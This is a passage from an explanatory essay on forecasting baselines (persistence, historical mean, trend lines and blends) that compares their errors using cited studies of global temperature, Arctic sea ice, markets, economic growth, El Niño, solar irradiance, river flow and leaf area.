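| Years forecast | No change | Holt's straight line | Damped trend |
|---|---|---|---|
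| 1948–1967 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1968–1991 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 1992–2007 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Whether extending the trend beats persistence depends on the period. Temperatures rose quickly until about 1940, stayed roughly level until about 1970, and have risen since. Straight-line forecasts starting around 1940 extended a rise that was about to stop, and had nearly twice the error of persistence. For 1992–2007, they had less than half the error of persistence.

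The differences were also large at 20 years. Over 1958–2007, the straight line had an average error of 0.36 °C, against 0.20 °C for no change. For 2002–2007 alone, the straight line did better, with an error of 0.20 °C against 0.39 °C. But the 2002–2007 comparison uses only six forecasts, for consecutive years, and even the 16 ten-year forecasts for 1992–2007 cover little more than one and a half separate decades.

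A forecaster who looked at this record in 1991 would have had good reason to choose persistence. Its ten-year errors since 1948 had averaged 0.13 °C, compared with 0.22 °C for the linear trend. But the trend forecast was much more accurate for the next 16 years.

The damped trend avoided the overshoot after 1940 but missed nearly all of the later gain. In every period, its errors were close to those of the no-change forecast. Fildes and Kourentzes fitted its parameters to one-year-ahead errors, and year-to-year noise in temperature is large compared with the yearly warming, so the fitted trend presumably faded within a few years.

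Noise also explains why trends were much less useful for individual places. For six locations, including Athens, Khartoum and Manaus, the straight line's ten-year errors over 1992–2007 averaged 96% of persistence's errors, compared with 44% for the global average. Local variations largely cancel out in a global average, so the shocks are smaller relative to the drift and the condition δ² > σ²/T is easier to meet.

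Fildes and Kourentzes also tested ten-year forecasts from a Hadley Centre climate model that started from observed conditions. For 1992–2007, its average error was 0.13 °C, better than the no-change forecast but worse than the straight line. Combining the two sets of forecasts reduced the model's standard error by 18%, though they used the same data to estimate the best combination. The climate scientist Keenlyside (2011) welcomed the study and noted that researchers had usually judged climate models by how well they reproduced the climate rather than how well they predicted it.

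### What temperatures did next

Both sides published forecasts that anyone can now check. Green and colleagues' benchmark forecast put every year for the rest of the century within 0.5 °C of 2008. Fildes and Kourentzes used several methods to forecast the years after 2007. Their no-change forecast kept temperature at its 2007 level, while the damped trend and Holt's straight line gave rises of 0.22 °C and 0.30 °C by 2017.

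The temperature rose by 0.29 °C from 2007 to 2017, according to the annual figures in *Dashboard Data for Temperature Graph*, from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The straight line was almost exactly right, but such a close match for a single year is partly luck, since 2018 was 0.08 °C cooler than 2017.

The NOAA figures end in 2019, when temperature was 0.41 °C above 2008 and still inside Green and colleagues' range. The Climatic Research Unit's *HadCRUT5 Analysis* puts 2025 at 1.05 °C above the 1961–1990 average. NOAA's figure for 2008 is 0.41 °C on the same baseline, so 2025 was about 0.64 °C warmer than 2008. According to Osborn and Jones's *Global Temperature Record*, 2024 was 0.12 °C warmer than 2025.

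Comparing two different records could introduce an error of around 0.1 °C. Even so, 2024 was clearly outside the 0.5 °C range, and 2025 very probably was too, as was 2023, which was slightly warmer than 2025 in the same record. The forecast was meant to hold until 2100 but failed within 16 years. The Climatic Research Unit's *Global Temperature 2025* reports that 2023, 2024 and 2025 were the three warmest years in all seven datasets it compared.

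By the same rough comparison, temperature rose by about 0.5 to 0.6 °C from 2007 to 2025. Fildes and Kourentzes' forecasts, extended to 2025, give a rise of 0.47 °C for the straight line and about 0.3 °C for the damped trend. All three forecasts were too low, but the straight line is still the closest.

The IPCC's rate of 0.03 °C a year has turned out too high. From 1991 to 2025 it implied a rise of 1.02 °C, and the actual rise was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 °C. That is still much closer than no change. Repeating Green and colleagues' test from the 1991 starting point with NOAA's figures shows how much the result depended on when the test ended. The table gives the total absolute error of each forecast divided by that of persistence. The last column uses a trend of 0.016 °C a year, the average of the 25 annual changes before the forecast:

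| Forecasts for 1992 up to | IPCC rate | Average of previous 25 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 2008 | 1.03 | 0.49 |
| 2013 | 1.12 | 0.42 |
| 2019 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

One cool year, 2008, moved the IPCC rate from slightly better than persistence to slightly worse. The starting date also mattered, because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the next two years and so increased the error of any forecast of warming. By 2013 the projection looked even worse against persistence, but after six warmer years it looked better than persistence again.

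The moderate trend easily beat persistence at every end date, which suggests that the IPCC projection did badly because its rate was too steep, not because it predicted warming. But the choice to average over 25 changes benefits from hindsight. An average over 50 changes would have started in the unusually warm year of 1941 and given only 0.002 °C a year, almost the same as no change. The NOAA figures may also include revisions made after 1991.

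Green and Armstrong (2014) held to their position in *Forecasting global climate change*, arguing that forecasters should be conservative, which they define as properly using cumulative knowledge and not going beyond it. This is sensible advice, and it supports strong damping when a series has an unexplained trend. For global temperature, however, cumulative knowledge includes the cause of the trend. Osborn and Jones attribute the long-term warming mainly to greenhouse gases from human activities, whose concentrations have kept increasing. A damping parameter fitted to past temperatures does not account for this because it measures only how long earlier trends lasted.

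## When trend-following beats reversion to the mean

The choice between trend and mean reversion depends on what reverts and what it reverts to. A real exchange rate may return to a fixed average. Arctic sea ice recovers after an unusually bad summer, but towards a declining trend. A country whose national income has grown very fast usually slows to a more ordinary growth rate, but it keeps the income it has gained. Forecasting a return to the old average is therefore reasonable for the exchange rate but badly wrong for sea ice and income.

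### Four forecasts around a trend line

Suppose an index follows a straight line with a slope of b per period, plus a deviation that fades. The deviation has a variance of σ² and an autocorrelation of ρ_h. A forecaster could repeat the last value, use the average of the past n periods, extend the line, or extend the line and add ρ_h times the current deviation. If the forecaster knows the line, the expected squared errors h periods ahead are

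Persistence: 2(1 − ρ_h)σ² + h²b²

Historical mean: σ² + (h + (n − 1)/2)²b²

Trend line: σ²

Trend line plus fading deviation: (1 − ρ_h²)σ²

The historical mean does worst because an average of n periods already lags the index by (n − 1)/2 periods when the forecast begins. The table uses a slope of 0.1σ per period, a mean over 40 periods and ρ_h = 0.9^h, which makes ρ_10 equal to 0.35. The last column shows the effect of estimating the line from the same 40 periods. All errors are multiples of σ².

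| Forecast | 1 period ahead | 10 periods ahead | 10 periods ahead, line estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.21 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Historical mean | 5.2 | 9.7 | 9.9 |
| Trend line | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Trend line plus fading deviation | 0.19 | 0.88 | 1.8 |

(The historical mean's error rises from 9.7 to 9.9 because the last column includes the noise in the 40-period average.)

When the trend line is known, the best forecast ten periods ahead has 62% less squared error than persistence. That reduction falls to 21% if the line has to be estimated. A forecaster who extends the line without using the current deviation from it barely beats persistence.

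The slope is hard to estimate because deviations last for several periods, so a run of high values near the end of the record looks like a steeper slope. The slope's standard error, s, is 0.039σ in this example, but the usual regression formula, which assumes independent deviations, gives 0.014σ. A forecaster who relies on that formula will be far too confident in the trend.

For a stable index, the blend of the last value and the historical mean was the best of the simple forecasts. In this model, the estimated line with a fading deviation beats that blend whenever b is larger than s. The blend's expected squared error is higher by

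(b² − s²) × (h + (1 − ρ_h)(n − 1)/2)²

so the horizon changes the margin but not the winner. Here b is 2.6 times s, and the blend has an error of 6.2σ² ten periods ahead, against 1.8σ² for the trend forecast. If the index had no trend, the trend forecast would still have an error of 1.8σ², but persistence would have 1.3σ² and the blend only 1.0σ².

A wrong slope causes large errors at long horizons. Even if a forecast starts from the right level, an error of s in the slope adds about s²h² to the squared error h periods ahead. With s at 0.039σ, that is 0.15σ² at ten periods, 3.8σ² at fifty and 15σ² at a hundred. If the index is stable, assuming a fixed mean that is wrong by σ adds only σ² at any horizon. But if the trend is real, this error also grows with the horizon, because the index keeps moving away from the old mean.

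Many indices also have natural limits. The area of sea ice can't fall below zero, so a forecast that extends a downward trend must eventually fail, even if it has been accurate for decades.

### Arctic sea ice

Each summer since 2008, the Sea Ice Outlook has collected forecasts of the average extent of Arctic sea ice in September. Researchers compare them with a damped anomaly forecast, which has the same form as the best forecast in the model above. The damped anomaly forecast extends a line fitted to past Septembers and adds a share of the current deviation from trend. The share is the past correlation between deviations on the forecast's starting date and deviations in September, rescaled because the ice varies more at some times of year than at others.

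Blanchard-Wrigglesworth, Bushuk and colleagues (2023), in *Forecast Skill of the Arctic Sea Ice Outlook 2008–2022*, calculated the errors of the median forecast over those 15 years:

| Forecast from early | RMSE of the median forecast (million km²) | Compared with the damped anomaly forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June | 0.48 | Slightly better |
| July | 0.52 | No better |
| August | 0.36 | No better |

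Individual forecasts were less accurate than the median. Bushuk and colleagues report that September ice has a standard deviation of 0.54 million km² around its trend. That figure covers a different period, but it suggests that the median July forecast was hardly better than the trend line alone. The small advantage in June could be chance, since it rests on 15 Septembers.

The forecasters may have given too much weight to the previous year. Their median forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with the September they were predicting and 0.86 with the September before it. Yet one September's deviation from trend has a correlation of only 0.13 with the next September's. At that correlation, repeating last year's extent would give an RMSE of about 0.71 million km², before counting the year's expected decline. The 2023 paper found no satisfactory explanation for why forecasts from both physical and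 statistical models correlated more strongly with the previous September.

Forecasts made after the fact look much better. Bushuk and colleagues asked research groups to apply their current methods to past years, and received results from 17 statistical and 17 physics-based models. Over 2001–2020, the main comparison period, most models beat the trend line. Most also beat the damped anomaly forecast from 1 June and 1 July, but only about half did from 1 August, and most lost to it from 1 September. The damped anomaly forecast becomes harder to beat as September approaches because its squared error, (1 − ρ_h²)σ², shrinks towards zero as ρ_h rises towards 1.

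It is unclear why the same community does better in retrospect than in real time. Some groups corrected their models' biases with averages that may include later years, which Bushuk and colleagues acknowledge can inflate skill. The methods have also changed since the Outlook's early years. The real-time record is the better guide for someone who needs a forecast this summer.

Trends make these results harder to interpret because they raise correlations. In the model above, values ten periods apart have a correlation of about 0.72 over a 40-period record, but their deviations from the trend line have a correlation of only 0.35. Persistence therefore appears to explain half the variance, even though its squared error is more than twice that of the known trend line. Similarly, the median of the 34 models had a correlation above 0.9 with September ice over 1993–2021 from every starting date,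 but with the trend removed the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.97.

Walsh, Stewart and Fetterer (2019), in *Benchmark seasonal prediction skill estimates based on regional indices*, measured how much of persistence's apparent skill comes from the trend. They compared September ice with ice in earlier months, using records from 1953 to 2013. With the trend left in, persistence seemed to have skill several seasons ahead, both for total Arctic ice and for an index of shipping conditions off northern Alaska. Most of this skill vanished when they subtracted a trend made of two straight segments. After that, July ice in the East Siberian Sea explained about 16% of the variance in total September ice, and July ice in the Beaufort Sea about 10%.

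In Baffin Bay, the correlation between March and September ice depends on the period. It was zero over 1953–2013 but 0.34 over 1979–2013, when the ice was shrinking. Removing the trend lowered the correlation over the shorter period to 0.20, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in 35 years of data.

Walsh and colleagues probably overstate how much a forecaster could have learned from the trend. They used the whole record to choose the year when the trend line bends, typically in the 1990s, but nobody forecasting in 1995 could have known that the decline had just become steeper. A line fitted with hindsight also absorbs some slow deviations that a real forecaster could have carried forward. Even so, the trend clearly supplies most of the useful information in spring, and the current deviation becomes valuable only in the last two months or so.

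### Trend and reversal in financial markets

Trends in market prices continue over some time spans and reverse over others. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, measured this in shares, interest rates, currencies and commodities. They used minute-by-minute prices from 2010 to 2023, daily prices for 24 markets from 1990 to 2020, and monthly prices going back as far as 1692.

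Their measure of a trend's strength, here called x, is a weighted sum of past returns in excess of the market's long-run average. They scaled it to have a standard deviation of 1, so a value of 2 indicates a trend that would seldom arise by chance. In the daily data, the expected return on the next day, relative to the long-run average, was

0.0129x − 0.0062x³

in standard deviations of a daily return. The first term makes weak trends continue, and the second makes strong ones reverse. The two cancel at a strength of about 1.4, so by the time a trend is statistically convincing, it is more likely to turn than to go on. The effect is tiny throughout. At its largest for a continuing trend, when x is about 0.8, the expected extra return is 0.7% of a typical day's movement.

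| Length of the past trend | Return predicted | Weak trends tend to | Out-of-sample R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 16 minutes | Next minute | Reverse | 0.0055% |
| 1 hour to 1 day | Next minute | Continue | 0.0002% |
| 2 days to 4 years | Next day | Continue | 0.040% |
| 3 months to 1 year | Next month | Continue | 0.084% |
| 2 to 16 years | Next month | Reverse | 0.044% |

Weak trends tend to continue when they last between about half an hour and about two years, and to reverse when they are shorter or longer. Over many years, the pattern is the opposite of the one in that middle range, with weak trends tending to reverse and strong ones to continue, perhaps because some economies and commodities rise or decline for decades. Part of the reversal within minutes occurs because futures prices move in fixed steps, so the price bounces back and forth when the underlying value lies between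 two steps.

None of these patterns makes a price forecast much more accurate. The baseline for the R-squareds is the market's average return, which amounts to a random walk with drift. An R-squared of 0.040% for daily returns corresponds to predicting the direction correctly on about 51% of days, by the formula that links direction to R-squared gains. Traders who spread their money over many markets have profited from this small advantage, but it would be too small to notice in a comparison of RMSEs. It may also be disappearing, since Safari and Schmidhuber report that the tendency of trends to continue has weakened over the decades and estimate that it reaches zero between 2010 and 2030.

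Trends are more useful for predicting how much prices will move than for predicting their direction. In *Volatility Forecasts with Market Trends*, Safari and Schmidhuber (2026) forecast the variance of returns in a similar set of 24 markets from 1991 to 2026. Their baseline blends recent variance with its long-run average. They add the strength of recent price trends to this baseline because volatility tends to rise while prices are trending strongly, especially downwards. This differs from extending a trend in volatility itself.

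| Horizon | R-squared of the blend | R-squared with price trends added | Increase in R-squared | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.107 | 0.126 | 18% | 2% |
| 1 week | 0.231 | 0.265 | 14% | 4% |
| 1 month | 0.203 | 0.268 | 32% | 8% |
| 2 months | 0.168 | 0.238 | 41% | 8% |
| 3 months | 0.115 | 0.176 | 53% | 7% |

The paper reports the percentage increase in R-squared, which grows from 18% at one day to 53% at three months. The last column, which is not in the paper but follows from the two R-squareds, shows that trends remove only about 8% of the blend's squared error at one to two months and slightly less at three. The percentage increase in R-squared keeps growing mainly because the blend explains less at longer horizons, so the same improvement is divided by a smaller number.

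Some of the improvement may also come from how Safari and Schmidhuber built the model. They dropped weak terms and long trend lengths partly because doing so raised the out-of-sample R-squared, and then reported results on the same data. The gains at a month or more are probably too large for this to be the only cause.

### When growth rates revert but levels do not

Economic growth is the clearest case of a rate that reverts to its mean while the level does not. In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) compared growth in income per head from one decade to the next in up to 142 countries. The correlation between adjacent decades ranged from 0.24 to 0.36, so growth in one decade explained only 6% to 13% of the differences between countries in the next. For decades separated by twenty years, the correlations were between −0.02 and 0.15.

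These correlations are far below 0.5, the level at which persistence is as accurate as the historical mean. If the correlation is 0.3 and growth varies equally in both decades, repeating each country's last growth rate gives a squared error 40% larger than assigning every country the average. The best blend of the two has a squared error 9% smaller than the average alone. These figures slightly overstate the average's accuracy because they use the world growth rate of the decade being predicted, which no forecaster knows in advance.

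When a country's growth rate reverts toward the mean, its relative income follows a fading trend. Suppose a country grows 5 percentage points a year faster than average for a decade. With a coefficient of 0.3, its expected growth advantage is 1.5 points a year in the next decade and 0.45 in the one after. Its income rises by about 65% relative to the average country in the first decade, and the gap then widens more and more slowly until relative income has roughly doubled. A forecaster who extends the full trend will overshoot, but one who expects income to return to its old relative level will be even further off once the first decade's gains are large.

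Long-range forecasts have often assumed much more persistence than this. In 2012 the OECD projected that income per head would grow by 6.6% a year in China and 6.7% in India until 2030. An Australian government white paper projected growth of 7% for China and 6.75% for India until 2025, according to East Asia Forum's *Asiaphoria or Asiaphobia* (2014). Pritchett and Summers also recall Paul Samuelson's 1961 textbook, which gave the Soviet economy a substantial chance of overtaking the American one by the 1980s, and the belief in the late 1980s that Japan would keep outgrowing its competitors.

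They calculated how much the assumption matters for total output in 2033. China's output in 2013 was $8.9 trillion and India's was $1.8 trillion.

| Growth per head from 2013 | China in 2033 | India in 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the 2000–2010 rate (9.7% and 6.0%) | $60.0 trillion | $6.8 trillion |
| 7% in both countries | $36.2 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| Typical regression to the mean (3.9% and 3.0%) | $20.1 trillion | $3.8 trillion |
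| Falls at once to 2% | $13.9 trillion | $3.1 trillion |

The 3.9% prediction for China has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so growth of 7% for two decades would be about two standard errors above it, which would be unusual but not unheard of.

Pritchett and Summers also tested whether official forecasters underestimate reversion in general. Across the 185 countries in the International Monetary Fund's October 2013 forecasts, each extra percentage point of past growth was associated with 0.48 points of extra forecast growth over 2014–2018. In a comparable earlier period, it was associated with only 0.26 points of extra actual growth, with a standard error of 0.13. The gap suggests, but does not prove, that forecasters extrapolate too much. A regression on past growth also leaves out other good reasons forecasters may have had to expect particular countries to do well.

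Fast growth may last longer than slow growth. When Pritchett and Summers estimated the two separately, the coefficient averaged 0.44 for countries growing faster than the mean and 0.07 for those growing more slowly. Using 0.44 raises the prediction for China over the next decade to about 5% a year, still well below what extrapolation would give. Being large does not seem to make a country's growth more persistent. With China and India excluded, growth was less persistent in larger countries.

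Extrapolation works very well for a country that is already growing at the average rate. Denmark's income per head grew by 1.9% a year between 1890 and 1916. Extending that rate to 2010 gives a forecast of $23,212, in 1990 dollars adjusted for purchasing power, and the actual figure was $23,513. This is weak evidence for trend forecasts in general, because the long-run average across countries is about 2%, so a forecast of reversion to the mean would have been almost the same.

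### Conditions that favour each forecast

| Forecast | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|
| Persistence | The horizon is well short of the half-life, and any slope is too small or too uncertain to estimate |
| Historical mean, or a blend with the last value | The slope is smaller than its standard error, the horizon is near or beyond the half-life, and the mean has been stable |
| Trend line plus a fading deviation | The slope is clearly larger than its standard error, and whatever causes the trend is likely to continue |
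| Fading trend | The growth rate returns to normal, but the level keeps what it has gained |

A trend forecast can be more accurate than the blend but less accurate than persistence. In the 40-period example, the trend forecast beats the blend if the slope is above 0.039σ per period, but it beats persistence ten periods ahead only if the slope is above about 0.07σ. For slopes between those two values, persistence is the better choice at that horizon even though the index has a real trend.

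The length of the record matters more than the number of observations. Forty years of monthly sea-ice data contain 480 values but only one long decline, and the next decade depends mostly on whether that decline continues. Knowing why a trend should continue, as with global warming, can therefore be more useful than any statistical estimate of its slope. A decade of unusually fast economic growth gives much less reason to expect another.

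### Why unit-root tests often cannot decide

Economists often use a unit-root test to try to determine whether an index reverts to a mean. An index has a unit root if shocks to it are permanent, as in a random walk. The simplest version of the test regresses each change in the index on the previous level. The true coefficient is negative if the index reverts to a mean, because high values tend to precede falls. For example, it is −0.1 if deviations shrink by 10% per period, and zero for a random walk.

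With 40 observations, the standard error of this coefficient is about 0.07, so an index that reverts at 10% per period would typically give an estimate about 1.5 standard errors below zero. Rejecting a random walk at the usual 5% level requires an estimate about 2.9 standard errors below zero, because even a true random walk tends to give negative estimates in short samples. If the analyst also fits a trend line, the threshold rises to about 3.5, because a fitted line makes any wandering series look more like one that reverts.

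By this rough calculation, a typical estimate reaches the threshold of 2.9 only after about 160 periods, or 24 half-lives. The negative bias in the estimates makes the true requirement a little lower. For a real exchange rate with a half-life of five years, 24 half-lives are 120 years. Switching from annual to monthly data hardly helps, because it adds observations without adding half-lives.

A test that assumes a single straight trend may also fail to reject a random walk, even in a long record, if the trend bends. Arctic sea ice, for example, seems to revert closely to a line that became steeper in the 1990s, and the test would treat that bend as a large deviation that never fades.

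Failing to reject a unit root is therefore weak evidence for persistence. How much error each wrong choice adds matters more to a forecaster. For example, a forecaster might have 40 past periods of an index with no trend and need to forecast ten periods ahead. If deviations from the mean really shrink by 10% per period, persistence has a squared error 26% larger than the blend, which gives the last value a weight of 0.35. If the index is really a random walk, the blend has a squared error 54% larger than persistence. Raising the weight on the last value to two thirds gives a squared error only 4% larger than the blend's if the index reverts, and 14% larger than persistence's if it is a random walk.

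## How demanding the baseline should be

In *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, Allan Murphy applied the rule that the baseline should be the most accurate naive forecast. A blend of the last value and the mean is more accurate than either alone, so it is the proper baseline. Skill scores measured against it are lower, and Murphy expected the scores of many types of operational weather forecast to fall.

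How far a score falls depends on the autocorrelation. For a series with a stable mean, a forecast with a gain of G over persistence has a gain over the blend of

1 − 2(1 − G) ÷ (1 + ρ_h)

The table applies this to a forecast that removes 40% of persistence's squared error:

| ρ_h | Gain over persistence | Gain over the mean | Gain over the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 88% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
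| 0.2 | 40% | 4% | 0% |

At an autocorrelation of 0.9, the choice of baseline hardly matters as long as it isn't the mean. At 0.2, the whole gain comes from predicting a return to the mean. In the middle row, persistence and the mean are equally accurate, and even a forecaster who picks the better of the two reports twice the gain they would if they measured it against the blend.

### A stricter baseline for El Niño

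El Niño is a warming of the equatorial Pacific that recurs every few years, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. Forecasters track both by the sea surface temperature anomaly in a few standard regions, mainly Niño 3.4.

Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, argued that persistence was much too easy to beat. In the Niño 3 region, the sea surface temperature anomaly fell from 2.03 °C in September 1987 to 0.75 °C in January 1988. A persistence forecast would have kept the anomaly at 0.75 °C, but a strong La Niña arrived within months. Any model that predicted a return to normal would have counted as skilful, even though the cooling was already obvious.

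Their alternative, ENSO-CLIPER, is a set of regressions on the current anomaly, its recent trend and the time of year. Each forecast had 14 candidate predictors. Six were averages and trends of the index itself over one, three or five months, and the other eight were three-month averages and trends of four related indices. The procedure kept a predictor only if it was statistically significant and raised the explained variance by at least 2.5%. If no predictor qualified, the forecast was the mean.

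With five indices, twelve starting months and eight lead times, this produced 480 forecasting rules, each based on 43 years of data. On 1 January, for example, the forecast of Niño 3.4 for January to March is 0.065 °C plus 0.693 times December's anomaly, which is almost a plain blend. The forecast for April to June uses only recent trends, not the current level.

The extra predictors make little difference at short lead times. For Niño 3.4 at the most favourable starting dates, Knaff and Landsea expected both ENSO-CLIPER and persistence to explain 92% of the variance up to two months ahead. At six to eight months, they expected ENSO-CLIPER to explain 64% and persistence 50%, and at nine to eleven months, 41% and 17%. Hurricane forecasters had long used similar baselines for storm tracks and intensity.

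### The verdict on 1997–98

The very strong El Niño of 1997–98 was the first major one that many groups forecast in real time. *How Much Skill Was There in Forecasting* (Landsea and Knaff, 2000) compared twelve models with ENSO-CLIPER over seven consecutive seasons, from just before the event to just after it. Some models were statistical, and others simulated the physics of the ocean and atmosphere.

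None had a lower RMSE than ENSO-CLIPER at any lead time up to eight months. A model from the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction (NCEP), which simulated the ocean and atmosphere together, was among the closest. The table gives RMSEs for Niño 3.4, and the last two columns are calculated from them:

| Months ahead | Persistence | ENSO-CLIPER | NCEP model | Model's gain over persistence | Model's gain over ENSO-CLIPER |
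|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.19 °C | 0.40 °C | 0.48 °C | 84% | −44% |
| 3–5 | 1.96 °C | 0.77 °C | 0.82 °C | 82% | −13% |
| 6–8 | 2.06 °C | 1.06 °C | 1.11 °C | 71% | −10% |

The same forecasts show high skill when measured against persistence but do slightly worse than ENSO-CLIPER, a baseline built from a few regressions. At lead times of nine to fourteen months, only two models had an RMSE more than 5% lower than ENSO-CLIPER's, and both were statistical.

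A 1998 article in *Science* was headlined "Models win big in forecasting El Niño", but the evaluation behind it covered only the onset. The NCEP model predicted the onset well, with an RMSE 31% below ENSO-CLIPER's six to eight months ahead, but it did badly on the decay. No model predicted both well that far ahead, and all of them, including ENSO-CLIPER, missed at least half of the peak warming.

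Landsea and Knaff acknowledge that seven forecasts per lead time, all from one event, are too few to rank the models. A 10% difference in squared error could easily be chance. The difference between the two baselines is far too large to be chance, so the case against plain persistence is much stronger than the case against any particular model.

### How forecasters judge El Niño models now

In much recent work, the main result is usually the longest lead time at which the correlation between forecast and observed anomalies stays above 0.5. This work reports neither an RMSE ratio nor a gain over persistence. The lead time was 81 five-day periods, or about 13 months, for an ocean model in *Tracing Uncertainties of Extreme El Niño Prediction to Mesoscale Ocean Currents* (2026). It was 20 months for a neural network in *Long-term prediction of ENSO with physics-guided Deep Echo State Networks*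 (2026) and 26 months for another in *Diffusion Models Bridge Deep Learning and Physics in ENSO Forecasting* (2025).

These horizons are impressive, but a correlation of 0.5 is a lenient threshold. At the end of the quoted range, an unbiased forecast that varies as much as the observations is no more accurate than forecasting the mean. Even with its swings damped by the optimal amount, its squared error is only 25% lower than the mean's.

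The three horizons aren't comparable with one another either. Panahi and Bracco (2026) explain in *LatENSO v1.0* that published results differ in their test years, data and averaging, so they refitted several leading models on identical data for 1981–2024. The 20-month neural network had an average correlation of 0.667 over horizons of one to eighteen months. XRO, a set of fitted equations for Pacific temperature, ocean heat and eight other climate indices, had 0.685. A version of XRO that replaces the indices from other oceans with two patterns learned by a neural network had 0.673. These differences are within sampling error.

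Beron-Vera (2026), in *Predictability of El Niño from Delayed Observations*, reports errors relative to both persistence and the mean. One of the models is a neural network that predicts Niño 3.4 from its current value and a few earlier ones, up to 15 months old. Beron-Vera also trained a network on the current value alone. That network can learn only how much an anomaly of a given size usually fades, so it is effectively a fitted blend. Squaring the published RMSE ratios gives the first network's gains over all three:

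| Horizon | Over persistence | Over the mean | Over the network with only the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 19% | 94% | 21% |
| 3 months | 35% | 72% | 29% |
| 6 months | 43% | 33% | 23% |

As the horizon grows, the forecasts seem to get better relative to persistence but much worse relative to the mean. The last column shows the contribution of the earlier values alone, a fairly steady 20% to 30%. At nine to twelve months, Beron-Vera's forecasts still beat persistence but were barely better than the mean. A linear regression on the same values did about as well as the neural network.

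Some new tests still use plain persistence as the zero point. To score climate models built by AI agents, Zhang and colleagues add up a model's RMSEs at horizons of one to twelve months, divide by the same sum for persistence, and subtract the ratio from 1. They argue that a model can improve on persistence only by capturing how anomalies grow, decay and reverse, but a blend should also earn a positive score, and it captures only the decay. The sum also gives most weight to the longest horizons, where persistence is least accurate.

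### Solar power

Solar forecasters have changed their baseline the most. They divide the measured sunlight by what a cloudless sky would give at that hour, which removes the predictable effect of the sun's movement. They then assume that this ratio, the clear-sky index, stays constant. Many papers call this smart persistence.

Voyant and colleagues compared simple forecasts at Ajaccio in Corsica. The errors below are RMSEs as a percentage of average sunlight, and the last column is based on squared error:

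| Horizon | Persistence | Blend | Blend's gain over persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 22.1 | 21.3 | 7% |
| 2 hours | 31.8 | 27.7 | 24% |
| 4 hours | 47.6 | 32.5 | 53% |
| 6 hours | 55.0 | 34.0 | 62% |
| 10 hours | 49.3 | 34.8 | 50% |

The gains at four and six hours exceed 50%, the most a blend can achieve on a stable series with positive autocorrelation. This is likely because the clear-sky index is unreliable when the sun is low, and persistence applies a bad morning reading to the bright middle of the day.

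The historical mean had an error of about 71% at every horizon, but it seems to have been a single constant for all daylight hours. A mean that varied with the sun's position would probably have had an error close to the blend's 35% at long horizons. The solar figures for "climatology" therefore need the same care as those for persistence, because a mean without a daily cycle is a weak baseline.

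A better baseline can remove most of a model's apparent gain. Voyant and colleagues mention a neural network whose one-hour forecasts on the same data had an error just under 20%. Its gain is about 18% over persistence and 12% over the blend, but only 5% over an average of four simple forecasts, which had an error of 20.5%.

Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, measured the effect across the whole field. They collected 4,687 skill scores, all based on RMSE, from 188 papers. A regression then estimated how the scores varied with the baseline, the horizon, the climate, the type of model and other features. The table compares the effect of the baseline with the advantage of the best class of models, which combines several methods and forecasts, over ordinary time-series methods. All figures are percentage points of skill:

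| Horizon | Plain persistence instead of the blend | Smart persistence instead of the blend | Best class of models instead of time-series methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | +16 | +11 | +13 |
| 1 to 6 hours | +52 | +27 | +21 |
| Over 6 hours | +11 | +9 | +7 |

Using plain persistence as the baseline raised the score more than using the best type of model did. These comparisons are between papers rather than between two scores for the same forecast, so unmeasured differences between the studies may explain part of the effect. The 52-point figure also partly reflects the sun's movement, which plain persistence does not account for.

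The horizon affected the scores in a similar way. Within the first hour, skill scores rose by about 3 points for each additional ten minutes, presumably because persistence lost accuracy faster than the forecasts did.

Nguyen and Müsgens recommend that everyone use the blend of smart persistence and the mean. In *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks*, Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland (2022) reached the same conclusion with data from four sites in south-eastern South America. For hourly data, the blend had by far the lowest RMSE of the simple baselines and almost matched a regression on the last five values. By mean absolute error, however, persistence was competitive up to about three hours ahead. The most demanding baseline therefore depends on the error measure as well as the horizon.

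### When the customary baseline is the mean

Hydrologists' usual score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is a level R-squared, so its baseline is the average flow. That baseline is very weak for a large river, whose flow changes slowly from day to day.

Suppose that daily flows have an autocorrelation of 0.95 at one day and 0.60 at ten days. Persistence has an R-squared of 2ρ_h − 1, where ρ_h is the autocorrelation at horizon h, which gives 0.90 at one day and 0.20 at ten. Now suppose a model has an R-squared of 0.70 at both horizons. At one day it leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and persistence leaves 10%, so the model's squared error is three times as large. At ten days persistence leaves 80% unexplained, so the model's squared error is about 62% smaller. A hydrologist who saw only the model's two scores could not tell that it did worse than persistence at one day and better at ten.

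A strong seasonal cycle also inflates the score. If snowmelt causes a flood every spring, the average for the date might explain 60% of the variance, so forecasting that average would score 0.60. A model that scores 0.75 removes 37.5% of the squared error left by that forecast, a respectable gain but much smaller than 0.75 suggests.

The mean is a fairer baseline when no recent value exists. For example, when hydrologists estimate the flow of an ungauged river from rainfall, they have no earlier measurement to use as a baseline. Scoring against the mean becomes a problem when they forecast the flow of a gauged river, where yesterday's flow is available.

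### What a seasonal mean would show for leaf area

In *A Sequence-to-Sequence ConvLSTM Approach for Leaf Area Index Forecasting*, Ruan and Lu trained a neural network to forecast leaf area for every square kilometre of a region centred on Texas and Oklahoma. They built it on data from 2002 to 2022 and tested it on data from 2023 to 2025. The 14-day version's RMSE was 30% lower than persistence's. The 30-day version's was 35% lower, at 0.36 against 0.56 for the longest lead time, which is a 59% reduction in squared error.

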